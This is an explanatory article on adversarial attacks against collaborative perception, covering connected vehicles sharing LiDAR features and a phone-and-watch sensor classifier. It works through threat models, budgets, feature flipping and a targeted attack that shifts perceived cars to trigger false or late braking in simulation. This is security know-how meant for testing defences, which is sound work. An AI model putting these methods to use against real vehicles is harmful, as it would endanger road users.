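# Untargeted adversarial attacks on distributed and collaborative perception

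## How several participants produce one prediction

Collaborative perception combines data from several vehicles, sensors or devices into one judgement about the world, such as which objects surround a car or what a phone's owner is doing. Each source of data is a participant, and the machine that combines the data is the receiver. In some systems the receiver is a central computer, called the fusion centre. In others it is one of the vehicles, which researchers call the ego vehicle because its own prediction is under study. Papers often say "agent" instead of "participant", and "collaborative inference" instead of "collaborative perception" when the task has little to do with seeing.

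An adversarial attack on such a system changes what a participant sends in order to make the receiver's prediction wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it causes a particular wrong prediction.

### Two running cases

The smaller case comes from *CoPur*, a paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The paper uses ExtraSensory, a collection of smartphone and smartwatch measurements, and divides the sensors into ten participants: phone accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, watch accelerometer, compass, location, audio, phone state (battery, wifi, ringing mode), surroundings (light, air pressure, humidity, temperature) and time of day. The fusion centre predicts whether the user is sitting. An app could use this prediction to pick music that suits what the user is doing. One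 sensor is rarely enough, since a phone on a desk gives much the same accelerometer reading whether its owner is sitting beside it or has gone for a run. The ten participants do not communicate with one another, and the fusion centre never receives their raw data.

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies V2VNet, a model that combines LiDAR scans from several vehicles, up to seven in the paper's test scenes. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses. On each vehicle, a neural network turns the scan into a feature map, a grid of numbers covering the ground as seen from above, and the vehicle broadcasts that map. The vehicle making a prediction, called the ego vehicle, shifts and rotates each map it receives to line up with its own position, merges the maps, and outputs boxes around the objects it detects. All the vehicles do this at the same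 time, each as the ego vehicle for its own prediction.

### The pipeline

A feature is a number that a neural network computes on the way from raw data to an answer. Each participant runs an encoder, the part of the network that produces these numbers, and the numbers it transmits are called shared features. Training determines what each feature means, and Tu and colleagues point out that two networks with the same task, architecture and training data can still learn very different features. A person cannot judge whether a list of features is plausible by looking at it, as they could with a photograph.

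The whole pipeline fits in one line:

$$\hat{y} = H\big(A(m_1, \ldots, m_N)\big), \qquad m_i = F_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the raw data of participant $i$, $F_i$ its encoder, $m_i$ the features it sends, and $N$ the number of participants. The fusion step is $A$, the output stage is $H$, and the prediction is $\hat{y}$.

In the phone-and-watch case, every $F_i$ is different because sound and movement need different processing. $A$ joins the ten lists of features end to end, so each participant's features occupy a fixed block of the combined list. $H$ is a binary classifier. In the vehicle case, all the cars run the same encoder. $A$ aligns the maps and merges them with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between vehicles. $H$ then produces the boxes, each with a confidence score.

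The choice of $A$ affects how much one participant can change the prediction. Tu and colleagues also tested a simulated set-up in which cameras around a table represent a fleet of drones and the fusion step takes the mean of the aligned features. With five participants, a change of 1 in one participant's feature value moves the mean by 0.2. If $A$ instead joins the features end to end, each participant's features reach the output stage unchanged, and their influence depends on the weights there.

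### Why participants share, and at which stage

A car on its own cannot detect what lies behind a truck or beyond the range of its sensors, and bad weather shortens that range. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) simulated the standard example, in which roadside equipment detects a pedestrian hidden behind delivery trucks and alerts an approaching automated car. FHWA's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* (2026) puts the reduction in pedestrian collisions at up to 98 percent in scenarios built around a hidden pedestrian, where sharing ought to help most.

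Participants can share data at three stages of processing, and the stage determines what a dishonest participant can alter. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) discusses all three.

In early fusion, the participants send raw data, and the receiver does all the processing. This keeps the most information and needs the most bandwidth, more than Zhang and colleagues consider practical. A dishonest participant can add, delete or move points in its scan. To place a false car, it must produce points that a real scanner could plausibly have recorded there.

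In late fusion, each participant runs a complete detector and sends only the resulting boxes, which keeps messages tiny but loses finer detail. A dishonest participant can attack by editing its list of boxes. Receivers commonly merge boxes by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and discards the others, so a shifted box with a high score can displace the correct one. Zhang and colleagues call attacks at this stage trivial.

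The equation above describes intermediate fusion, which according to Zhang and colleagues is the dominant arrangement in research. Shared features take less bandwidth than raw scans and keep more information than a list of boxes. The attacker can put any numbers into $m_i$, but they must still have the intended effect after fusion with the honest vehicles' features and after the output stage. Zhang and colleagues rate this the hardest setting for a targeted attack that shifts a chosen car by a chosen distance. An attacker that only needs to cause some error has an easier task, and one in Liu and colleagues' sensor experiments just reverses the sign of its features and enlarges them.

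Sharing data at any stage gives attackers more ways in. To mislead a car that works alone, an attacker has to interfere with that car's own sensors or software. If the car receives data from six others, its prediction also depends on their sensors and software, which it cannot inspect. Liu and colleagues stress that the fusion centre has no access to the raw data behind the features, so an attacker may send features of enormous size. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because they establish who sent a message but not whether its content is true.

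However, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, notes that enough independent, honest sources may allow a receiver to identify manipulated data. How much this helps depends on how far the sources' observations overlap. Data from two cars with the same view of a junction can be compared, but if only one car can see behind the truck, no other source can contradict its data, which are the data the ego vehicle needs most. Overlap is even harder to find in the phone-and-watch case, because a microphone and a compass measure different things.

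### Loss, gradient, perturbation and norm

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If the user is sitting and the model assigns "sitting" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each number that can be changed. Developers train a network by computing the gradient with respect to its weights and adjusting them to reduce the loss. An attacker with access to the model can compute the gradient with respect to its own message $m_i$ and adjust the message to increase the loss.

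The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the message $m_i$, so the receiver gets $m_i + \delta$. A norm measures the perturbation's size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the message, and the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many attacks keep the norm of $\delta$ below a limit $\varepsilon$, called the budget, so that the altered message stays close to the original.

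How much an attacker can change a message depends on the norm used to measure the budget, as well as the budget's size. Suppose an honest participant would send (2, −1), and the gradient of the loss at that point is (0.5, −2). Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the attacker raises the first number by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which increases the loss by about 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the attacker does best by moving along the gradient, which changes almost only the second number and increases the loss by about 0.21. The difference is small with two numbers but much larger for the feature maps that Zhang and colleagues describe, which have around 140,000 locations. Even at one number per location, changing each by 0.1 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 37.

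Tu and colleagues use an $\ell_\infty$ budget because they want messages that a receiver cannot tell from honest ones, while Liu and colleagues set no limit. Testing a defence in the bounded setting therefore doesn't establish whether it works in the unbounded one.

### Scoring a detector

Testers can score a classifier by counting its right and wrong predictions. A detector outputs boxes, which can be more or less in the right place, so testers first need to measure how well each predicted box overlaps the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

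If a car is 4 m long and 2 m wide and its predicted box is 1 m too far forward, the predicted and true boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 m². Together they cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is instead 1 m too far to the side, the shared area is 4 m², the joint area is 12 m², and the IoU is 0.33. Zhang and colleagues give a value of about 0.45 for a 1 m shift of a 4 m car, which falls between the two. Converting an error in metres into an IoU therefore requires knowing the direction of the error.

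A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a real object reaches a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7. The box that is 1 m too far forward passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7, where it counts as both a false positive and a missed car.

Average precision (AP) turns all the detections into a single score. The tester sorts them by confidence, goes down the list, and at every correct detection notes the precision, meaning the share of detections so far that are correct. AP is the sum of these values divided by the number of real objects, so an object that the detector never finds contributes zero. (Some benchmarks smooth the values first, which changes the result a little.) Here is an invented example with four real cars, one of which the detector misses even without an attack:

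| Situation | Detections, most confident first | AP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | right, right, wrong, right | 0.69 |
| Attack adds a false car with top confidence | wrong, right, right, wrong, right | 0.44 |
| Attack makes the second car disappear | right, wrong, right | 0.42 |
| Attack adds a false car with the lowest confidence | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.69 |

In the first row the calculation is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4. The false car and the missing car lower AP by almost the same amount, although the false car might cause needless braking and the missing car a collision. The faint false car doesn't lower AP at all. AP also doesn't depend on where an error is, so a false car directly ahead and one three streets away lower it equally if their confidence is the same. A drop in AP is good evidence that an attack has damaged the detector, but weak evidence of how dangerous the damage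 would be.

Research on vehicles often uses three public datasets. A tester replays the recordings, alters what one participant sends, and compares the scores with and without the change. OPV2V contains scenes from a driving simulator in which several connected cars record the same traffic. V2X-Sim is also simulated and adds roadside sensors. DAIR-V2X contains real recordings from China, but each pairs only one vehicle with roadside equipment, and two viewpoints are too few for any defence that relies on a majority of honest participants.

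### What vehicles on the road exchange today

Cars on the market that communicate directly send hazard warnings and reports about themselves. Lists of detected objects appear in published standards and demonstrations. Most attack research on vehicles focuses on learned features, which appear in neither the deployed services nor the European message standard.

Europe has the clearest documentation of what communicating vehicles should send. *Features* (2025), from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, the industry body that writes common specifications for European manufacturers, lists the following: the vehicle's own position, speed and dimensions at regular intervals, notice of hazards it has detected, and, if it has suitable sensors, the objects it perceives. The vehicle signs its messages. The consortium says the use cases behind this list are not a mandatory set, so a given car may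 not do everything on it. It describes only the "Day 1" stage of services as deployed in the real world, and sharing perceived objects belongs to Day 2.

Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* reports that the company has built more than two million cars with Day 1 technology for Europe, and Traffic Technology Today quotes Toyota engineer Juan Alamo as saying that European roads have 2.5 million equipped vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units. In the Volkswagens, the system displays warnings to the people in the car, so a false message can produce a false warning. This is much less serious than a false object in the input of an automated driving system. This difference may shrink, because the consortium's specification already requires vehicles to make received information available to their automated driving functions.

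ETSI defines a message for object lists, with sections for the sender, its sensors, the regions it can perceive and the objects it has perceived, but none for learned features. Checking whether the content of a received message is valid is optional. The American counterpart, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), also specifies how to describe detected objects. FHWA demonstrated it with real vehicles in Atlanta in 2025, when an automated car yielded to a pedestrian whom only a roadside camera could detect. FHWA still lists the move to deployment-ready solutions as future work.

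Regulation has not forced faster deployment. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU* (2026), the Commission adopted rules for cooperative transport systems in 2019, but Parliament and the Council objected and the rules never entered into force. In *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, the industry association 5GAA reports a road demonstration in which two vehicles shared sensor data to warn of a pedestrian, and expects mass deployment of the underlying radio technology to begin between 2026 and 2029.

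Attacks that falsify boxes therefore apply to existing message formats, while attacks on shared features apply to prototypes. A faster radio alone would not turn those prototypes into products, because separately trained encoders produce incompatible features. Manufacturers who wanted intermediate fusion across brands would have to agree on a common encoder or on adapters that translate between their encoders' features.

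## Specifying the attacker and the measure of damage

A claim that a collaborative system is secure is testable only if it specifies an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, calls the description of an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the same three properties and by the stage at which they occur. Attacks that falsify messages between participants occur at the deployment stage, after training.

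A tester can write the threat model as three lines, and should fill in each one separately, because an attacker may control many participants without knowing anything about the model, or control only one and know everything about it. The threat model also determines which results count against a claim. If developers state that their defence withstands changes up to a certain norm, a larger change that defeats it doesn't refute them, as Carlini and colleagues point out, though it may show that the defence has little practical value. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, success rates from different threat models measure different risks, so they can't be compared directly.

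### What the attacker controls

The first line starts with the number of dishonest participants, which Liu and colleagues write as a fraction α of the total, and should also name them. In one of their untargeted tests, the last three of the ten sensor groups are dishonest. Judging by the order in which the paper lists the groups, these are phone state, surroundings and time of day. Both accelerometers stay honest. Three dishonest motion sensors might do more or less damage, so a tester should repeat the attack with different participants. In *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026), the attacker chooses a fixed set of vehicles before the attack begins, and the set may include the ego vehicle. A defence that treats the ego vehicle's data as a trusted reference fails under that assumption.

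Next comes any limit on the size of the change. Liu and colleagues set none. The attacker in *GLST* (2026), a paper on defending vehicles against several attackers at once, has to keep the norm of its perturbation below a budget ε. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, study vehicles with different sensors and encoders, whose features can differ greatly in scale. They therefore tie the limit for each number $\delta_j$ of the perturbation to the ego vehicle's own features $e_j$:

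$$|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \cdot \max\big(|e_j|,\ \bar{e}\big)$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average absolute size of the ego vehicle's features. If those features are 3.0, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.4, then $\bar{e}$ is 1.0. At ε = 1.0, the value used in the main tests, the attacker may change the first feature by up to 3.0 and each of the others by up to 1.0, which is ten times the size of the second feature. A bounded attack can therefore make large changes, and a reader needs the formula as well as the value of ε to know how large.

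A receiver that rejects absurd feature values also limits an otherwise unlimited attacker. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) requires its attacker to keep features within the range that the format defines, because a receiver could easily spot absurd values. A fair test of a system with such a check should leave it switched on.

### Why signing does not stop an insider

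A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a message's content is accurate, because the car signs the message after the encoder has computed the features and the software has packed them. An attacker who controls the car's software can change the features before signing, and the message will still pass the receiver's signature check. Zhang, Jin and colleagues give this as the reason the security rules in vehicle communication standards cannot block data fabrication.

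Signing still narrows the range of attackers to specify. It keeps out anyone without a valid identity and prevents an insider from altering other participants' messages unnoticed. Wang and colleagues write that signing also cannot prevent an attack by someone on the participant's communication link. That can only be true if the attacker changes the data before the car signs them, since any later change would invalidate the signature.

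An attacker can become an insider in several ways. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) lists flaws in a vehicle's software, supply-chain tampering and malicious people on the inside. A car's owner also has physical access to it. Running the perception software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware, could let a receiver confirm that nobody had modified the program. Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider this hard to deploy and open to side-channel attacks, which work by observing the hardware's behaviour from outside. It would also protect only the computation, so an attacker could still feed false readings into the sensor, and the software would encode them faithfully.

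### What the attacker knows

A blind attacker knows only its own features. The field's usual terms don't fit this case well. "Black-box" often describes an attacker that lacks the model but can query it and see the outputs, as in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019). A blind attacker cannot query the model this way. The closest term is "no-box", which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses for an attacker with neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it.

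At the other end, a white-box attacker has the whole model. How realistic this is depends on which devices need a copy of it. Vehicles that share features usually run the same network, which a manufacturer or service provider trains centrally and installs in every car, so anyone who takes over one car also gets the model. In the phone-and-watch case, each sensor has only its own encoder, and the output stage stays at the fusion centre. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker there may not easily get the gradients their white-box attack uses, because computing them requires both the output stage and the honest participants' features.

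Partial knowledge covers everything between full knowledge and none, so the tester has to specify whether the attacker knows the model's weights, the correct labels, the messages that other participants send at the same moment, and the defence. Timing often determines whether the attacker can have those messages. A LiDAR vehicle produces ten to twenty scans a second, and the attacker must send its features before the receiver fuses that round of data. At that point, the attacker has seen only the others' previous messages. Zhang, Jin and colleagues criticise Tu and colleagues' attack for assuming that all the data of the current round are available. A tester can still use that assumption to look for the worst case, but should not present the result as what a car on the road could do.

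An evaluation should nearly always assume that the attacker knows the defence. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which requires a system to stay secure even when its design is public. They allow small secrets that the defender can replace easily and the attacker cannot extract. A receiver can therefore keep secret the random subset of participants it redraws for each prediction, but not the identity of a participant it always ignores, because anyone who can watch its predictions will eventually work that out.

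If an attacker's control and aim are fixed, more knowledge cannot make the attacker weaker. A system that withstands every white-box attack therefore also withstands every blind attack, but a system that withstands blind attacks may still be vulnerable to white-box ones.

### Any error or one chosen error

Let $\hat{y}(\delta)$ be the prediction when the dishonest participants add the perturbation δ to their messages, and let $y$ be the correct answer. The two aims are:

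$$\text{untargeted: } \hat{y}(\delta) \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \hat{y}(\delta) = t, \text{ where } t \neq y$$

The attacker picks the target $t$ in advance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same pair of definitions for an ordinary image classifier. A search algorithm can't follow these conditions directly, because a prediction that is simply right or wrong has no slope. It works with the loss instead. Writing $L(\delta, c)$ for the loss measured against class $c$, the attacker solves one of two problems, subject to whatever size limit the first line sets:

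$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta} L(\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta} L(\delta, t)$$

Suppose a classifier gives the true class a score of 2.0 and two wrong classes 1.5 and 0.3, and predicts whichever class scores highest. To cause any error, the attacker has to close the gap of 0.5 between the true class and its nearest rival. To make the classifier choose the class that scored 0.3, it has to close a gap of 1.7. An attacker that can shift the difference between two scores by 1.0 can therefore cause an error, but can't make the classifier choose that class. Lowering the true class's score doesn't help much with this, because the second class takes the lead once the true class falls below 1.5.

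A prediction that equals $t$ cannot equal $y$, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success. With the same knowledge and budget, the best possible untargeted attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best possible targeted attack. For the same reason, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* treats robustness against untargeted attacks as the stronger claim for a defence.

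Search algorithms don't always find the best attack, and Carlini and colleagues report cases in which trying each wrong class as a target works better than one untargeted run. In the example above, the original scores give a loss of 0.58. Raising the second class's score to 2.01 makes the prediction wrong and increases the loss to 0.79. Raising the third class's score to 1.9 instead increases the loss to 0.92, but the prediction is still right. An algorithm that only maximizes loss could therefore settle on the change that fails, so anyone testing a claim about untargeted attacks should also run targeted attacks and count any error they cause.

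With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same aim, because there is only one wrong answer. This applies to the phone-and-watch case, where Liu and colleagues' target is always the opposite of the truth. Their targeted test gives the attacker one participant and full knowledge of the model. The untargeted test described above gives the attacker three participants, which reverse and enlarge their features, and no knowledge of the model. The aim is the same in both tests, so it can't explain a difference between their results. The aims differ on the second dataset, NUS-WIDE, which has five labels and consists of images with text, split among four participants. The target is "grass", so an attack that turns "buildings" into "water" counts only as an untargeted success.

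### Missed, invented and misplaced objects

A detector outputs a set of boxes, which can be wrong in more ways than a single label. In *GLST*, the attacker's objective covers missed objects, false detections and inaccurate boxes, which together make up "any error" for a detector. The attacker increases a loss that compares the boxes predicted after fusion with the true ones.

Detectors make errors even when nobody attacks them, so a test that counts any error as a successful attack would record a success in nearly every busy scene. Testers usually measure how far average precision (AP) falls, but they should also record how many objects the detector missed, how many it reported that weren't there, and how far the matched boxes moved.

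An attacker's aim can fall anywhere between causing an arbitrary error and causing one particular error. Wang and colleagues' attacker wants the ego vehicle to miss objects but doesn't care which ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider an attacker who has to make an object appear or disappear at a designated place. They regard Tu and colleagues' untargeted approach, which creates as many erroneous bounding boxes as possible, as less effective and less stealthy because the attacker cannot control the outcome. That objection matters more to someone who wants to cause a specific accident than to an operator, who has to keep the system working even when the damage is not part of a plan.

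Here are four attacks written out in full:

| Test | Controls | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, feature flipping | Three of ten sensor groups, no size limit | Its own features only | Any wrong label |
| Liu and colleagues, gradient attack | One of ten sensor groups, no size limit | The model and the honest features | The opposite label |
| Wang and colleagues | One participant, limit relative to the ego vehicle's features | A substitute model and the messages on the channel | Missed objects, anywhere |
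| Zhang and colleagues (2026), driving tests | One vehicle, apparent shift of at most 0.5 m per frame | The perception model, but not the software that plans the driving | A chosen car in a chosen wrong place |

The last row limits how far a car appears to move in the world instead of the size of the numbers in the message. It also shows how the rule about targeted and untargeted success can fail in detection. If the attacker shifts a car 4 m long and 2 m wide by half a metre to the side, the true and false boxes have an IoU of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5 the detection still counts as correct, so the targeted attack has succeeded but AP, the measure of untargeted damage, doesn't change. A half-metre shift forwards gives an IoU of 0.78, which counts as correct even at a threshold of 0.7.

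### A targeted attack followed through to the brakes

Zhang and colleagues study shifts of this kind in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (May 2026). Their attacker is an insider with a valid identity that changes only its own data. It chooses a car near the victim and computes what LiDAR scanners would record if that car stood in the false position. It passes this artificial scan through the normal encoder and multiplies the resulting features by 1.2 to 3, depending on the model and dataset, so that they outweigh those from honest vehicles. A small neural network then makes a final correction. The whole computation takes about 36 milliseconds on a server, fast enough for a live attack.

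For single frames, the researchers drew random shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, with a small rotation. They counted an attack as successful if the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the false position, and also reported results at a stricter threshold of 0.7. The table compares their attack with an older gradient attack that they adapted for the same goal. AttFusion and CoBEVT are fusion models like V2VNet, and V2X-Real is a dataset from real vehicles and roadside sensors.

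| Model and dataset | New attack, IoU above 0.5 | New attack, IoU above 0.7 | Gradient attack, IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 75.0% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 94.0% | 57.3% | 9.0% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 93.3% | 54.7% | 15.1% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 76.0% | 46.0% | 18.5% |

The last column also suggests that the success measure is lenient. On OPV2V, the gradient attack left the average overlap with the false position practically unchanged, yet it "succeeded" in 9 to 15 percent of cases. When the false position is only a small shift away from the true one, the two overlap so much that a box that never moved can pass the 0.5 threshold. Probably around a tenth of the cases would count as successes with no attack. The new attack is far above that level, but the stricter threshold better measures how precisely it can place a car.

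Zhang and colleagues then applied shifts of at most 0.5 m over three consecutive frames and passed the detections to the software that tracks cars and predicts their paths. The small shifts added up to a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which the prediction step enlarged. The researchers counted a case as dangerous if the predicted path brought the chosen car within 3 m of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking. On OPV2V, 19 to 50 percent of cases were dangerous, depending on the model and on what the attacker knew about the prediction software, but on the real recordings only 7 to 11 percent were. The researchers selected cases in which the car was already near the victim, so the rates don't apply to traffic in general.

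In the results table, the average deviation of the predicted path on OPV2V is about 9.7 m when the attacker knows the prediction software. The text gives a median of about 9 m for the deviation the attacker was aiming for and about 3 m for the deviation it achieved. An average can exceed a median, but 9.7 m is close to the intended value, so 3 m is the safer number to quote.

Recorded data can't show how a car would react, so the researchers also ran the attack in the CARLA driving simulator. When they shifted the perceived position of a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane, the victim braked without cause in 9 of 12 runs and slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h. When they shifted the perceived position of a real obstacle out of the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In two of the cases they describe, it hit the obstacle at 12 to 13 km/h.

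Existing defences rarely detected the driving attacks. At a setting that raises a false alarm in 5 percent of clean cases, a check for conflicts between the vehicles' maps of free space detected 5 to 13 percent of the attacks. The researchers' own defence, which compares features only around objects that matter for driving, detected 58 to 84 percent on OPV2V and 49 to 53 percent on V2X-Real. It mainly detects the enlargement of the features. In the single-frame tests on OPV2V, an attacker that left out both the enlargement and the final correction still succeeded in 42 to 68 percent of cases, and the defence detected it only 9 to 15 percent of the time.

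### Reference points

A score under attack means little on its own. The tester needs several other runs on the same scenes for comparison. Here is an invented set of results for one ego vehicle:

| Run | AP | What the comparison gives |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.80 | The clean score |
| One participant silent | 0.76 | The cost of losing its data |
| One participant sends random noise | 0.71 | The cost of a disturbance of that size |
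| One participant attacks | 0.48 | The cost of a designed disturbance |
| Ego vehicle ignores everyone | 0.60 | The value of taking part |

The attack lowers AP by 0.32, of which the ego vehicle would have lost 0.04 anyway if the participant had switched itself off. The attacked system also scores below the ego-only baseline of 0.60, so the ego vehicle would have done better on its own. An attack that lowered AP to 0.65 would still be serious, but collaboration would remain worthwhile.

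If there is a defence, the clean score should be measured with and without it, because a defence can cause errors of its own. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on clean data by 2 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 50. If one prediction in a thousand is under attack, the defence causes about 40 times as many errors as it prevents. It may still be worth using if the errors an attacker chooses are much more harmful than ordinary ones. Carlini and colleagues leave that judgement to the people who know the application.

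The ego-only baseline requires a receiver with its own sensors, which a fusion centre lacks. In the phone-and-watch case, a tester can instead use the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the attacked system scores lower, it is less accurate than a fixed answer that uses no sensor data.

Testing with a silent participant helps separate the effect of missing information from that of false information. Liu and colleagues call silence the missing-feature attack and found that it is not very effective alone. A participant can also be silent without any attack, for instance when a user denies an app access to the microphone. The tester has to say how the receiver handles the missing value, because filling in a zero adds a distortion unrelated to the lost information. If five participants would each send a feature value of 1 and the receiver takes the mean, leaving out the silent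 one keeps the mean at 1, while filling in a zero lowers it to 0.8.

Comparing an attack with random noise of equal size shows whether the attack does more than disturb the receiver, and it can reveal that the attack is badly tuned. Wang and colleagues tested a standard gradient attack on two fusion systems, HEAL and STAMP, whose clean AP was 0.866 and 0.899. The attack lowered AP only to 0.822 and 0.727, which could have been mistaken for robustness, but random noise within the same limits did more damage. The step size was wrong for these systems, and a better-tuned gradient search lowered AP to 0.277 and 0.136. If the attacker has no size limit, the tester should give the noise the same norm as the attack's perturbation.

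### Averages and repeated runs

An average can understate harm when an attack does great damage in a few scenes and none in the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' driving tests of AttFusion on OPV2V, an attacker that knew the prediction software reduced the smallest predicted distance between the two cars by an average of only 23 cm, from 4.63 m to 4.40 m. But in about a quarter of the cases that distance was under 3 m, whereas without an attack the distances clustered tightly around 4.6 m. The average change was small because the attack failed to bring the predicted paths closer together in more than half of the cases.

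Averaging over several attacks can understate the damage. Suppose one attack defeats a system in scenes 1 to 5 and another in scenes 6 to 10. Each leaves an accuracy of 50 percent, but an attacker that picks the right one for each scene leaves 0 percent. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell testers to take the worst result for each example before averaging. This suits a white-box attacker, which can try both attacks on its own copy of the model before it sends anything. A blind attacker cannot tell which attack will work, so testers should report each attack separately when they evaluate this kind of attacker.

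Results also vary from run to run, because training, the search for an attack and the simulation can all involve chance. Wang and colleagues repeat their attack with three random seeds and report the spread. In Liu and colleagues' white-box test on the phone-and-watch data, a defence that reconstructs the received features from patterns in clean data reached an accuracy of 53.6 percent, with a spread of 35.7 points on either side. Some runs must have been close to total failure and others close to normal operation, so the 53.6 percent figure is not representative of either. Another defence, which predicts from random subsets of the sensors, scored 59.6 percent with a spread of 27.5 points. These spreads are too wide to rank the two defences reliably.

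Small samples also make success rates uncertain. The false braking in CARLA occurred in 9 of 12 runs, which gives a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 43 to 95 percent. For 4 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 12 to 74 percent. Zhang and colleagues add that braking did not always recur when they reran the simulation on roads where their search had found a working attack. Keeping only the best of several attempts overstates the danger, and a single attempt may miss it, so the number of attempts belongs next to the success rate.

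## Testing with an attacker that knows only its own features

The cheapest attack to test takes a single multiplication. A dishonest participant computes its features in the normal way, reverses their sign, enlarges them and sends the result. Liu and colleagues introduced this in *CoPur* as the distributed feature-flipping attack. If $m_i$ stands for the participant's true features and $A$ for the amplification, the receiver gets

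$$m_i' = -A\,m_i$$

With an amplification of 10, the features (2, −1, 0.5) become (−20, 10, −5).

An attacker can carry out this attack without knowing the receiver's model, the training data, the correct label or the other participants' features. According to *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, the attack was designed this way partly for realism, because a dishonest sensor would struggle to obtain any of that information. It was also designed to defeat defences that project the received features onto patterns learned from clean data. Several attackers can use the attack without communicating, since each applies the same rule to its own features.

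Similar attacks already existed against model training. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending gradients, or updates based on them, to a server. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attackers that reverse the sign of their own gradients without knowing anyone else's, which pushes the model towards a higher loss. This damage stays in the model, whereas feature flipping leaves the model unchanged and affects individual predictions only while the attack continues.

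### Why reversing the sign works

Take a linear classifier that decides between "sitting" and "not sitting". It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so every participant makes a contribution $c_i$ to the total score $s$. A positive score means "sitting". (A constant term is left out here.) If participant $a$ flips its features, its contribution changes from $c_a$ to $-A\,c_a$, and the new score is

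$$s' = s - (1+A)\,c_a$$

Now suppose that $M$ participants all contribute the same amount $c$ and that $k$ of them are attackers. The honest ones supply $(M-k)c$ and the attackers $-Akc$. The prediction changes once the second amount outweighs the first:

$$A > \frac{M-k}{k}$$

Among ten participants, a single attacker therefore needs an amplification above 9, two attackers need more than 4, and three need more than 2.33. If half the participants are attackers, any amplification above 1 is enough.

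The same ratio appears in *MANDERA* (2021), a paper on detecting malicious devices in federated learning. If each attacker sends the honest devices' average gradient multiplied by minus the ratio of honest to malicious devices, all the gradients sum to zero and the model learns nothing in that round. This attack requires knowing the honest average. A feature-flipping attacker can act without that knowledge, but then it can't tell how much amplification it needs.

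In practice, contributions to the score are unequal. If the attackers supply a share $p > 0$ of the score, they change the prediction when $A > 1/p - 1$. An amplification of 10 is therefore enough whenever they supply more than about 9 percent of the score. Suppose the score is 2.0, with 0.8 from the phone accelerometer and 0.05 from the time of day. An attacker controlling only the accelerometer needs an amplification above 1.5, while one controlling only the time of day needs an amplification above 39.

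The share can also exceed 100 percent, if the other participants together favour the opposite answer. Setting the attacker's features to zero is then enough to change the prediction. If the share is negative, the attacker's true features counted against the final answer, so flipping them strengthens that answer. A blind attacker doesn't know which case it is in, so it will sometimes correct an error by accident.

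This limits the damage even when nothing limits the amplification. As $A$ grows, the flipped contribution outweighs all the others, and the classifier gives the opposite of the answer that the attacker's own features favour. If those features favour the right answer in 70 percent of cases, accuracy approaches 30 percent. If they carry no information, accuracy approaches 50 percent, so an attacker with a nearly useless sensor can still reduce a good classifier to roughly chance.

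### The two experiments

Both experiments assume that nobody interferes with training. Liu and colleagues argue that the operator of the fusion centre owns the sensors and can protect them well during training but less well in daily use.

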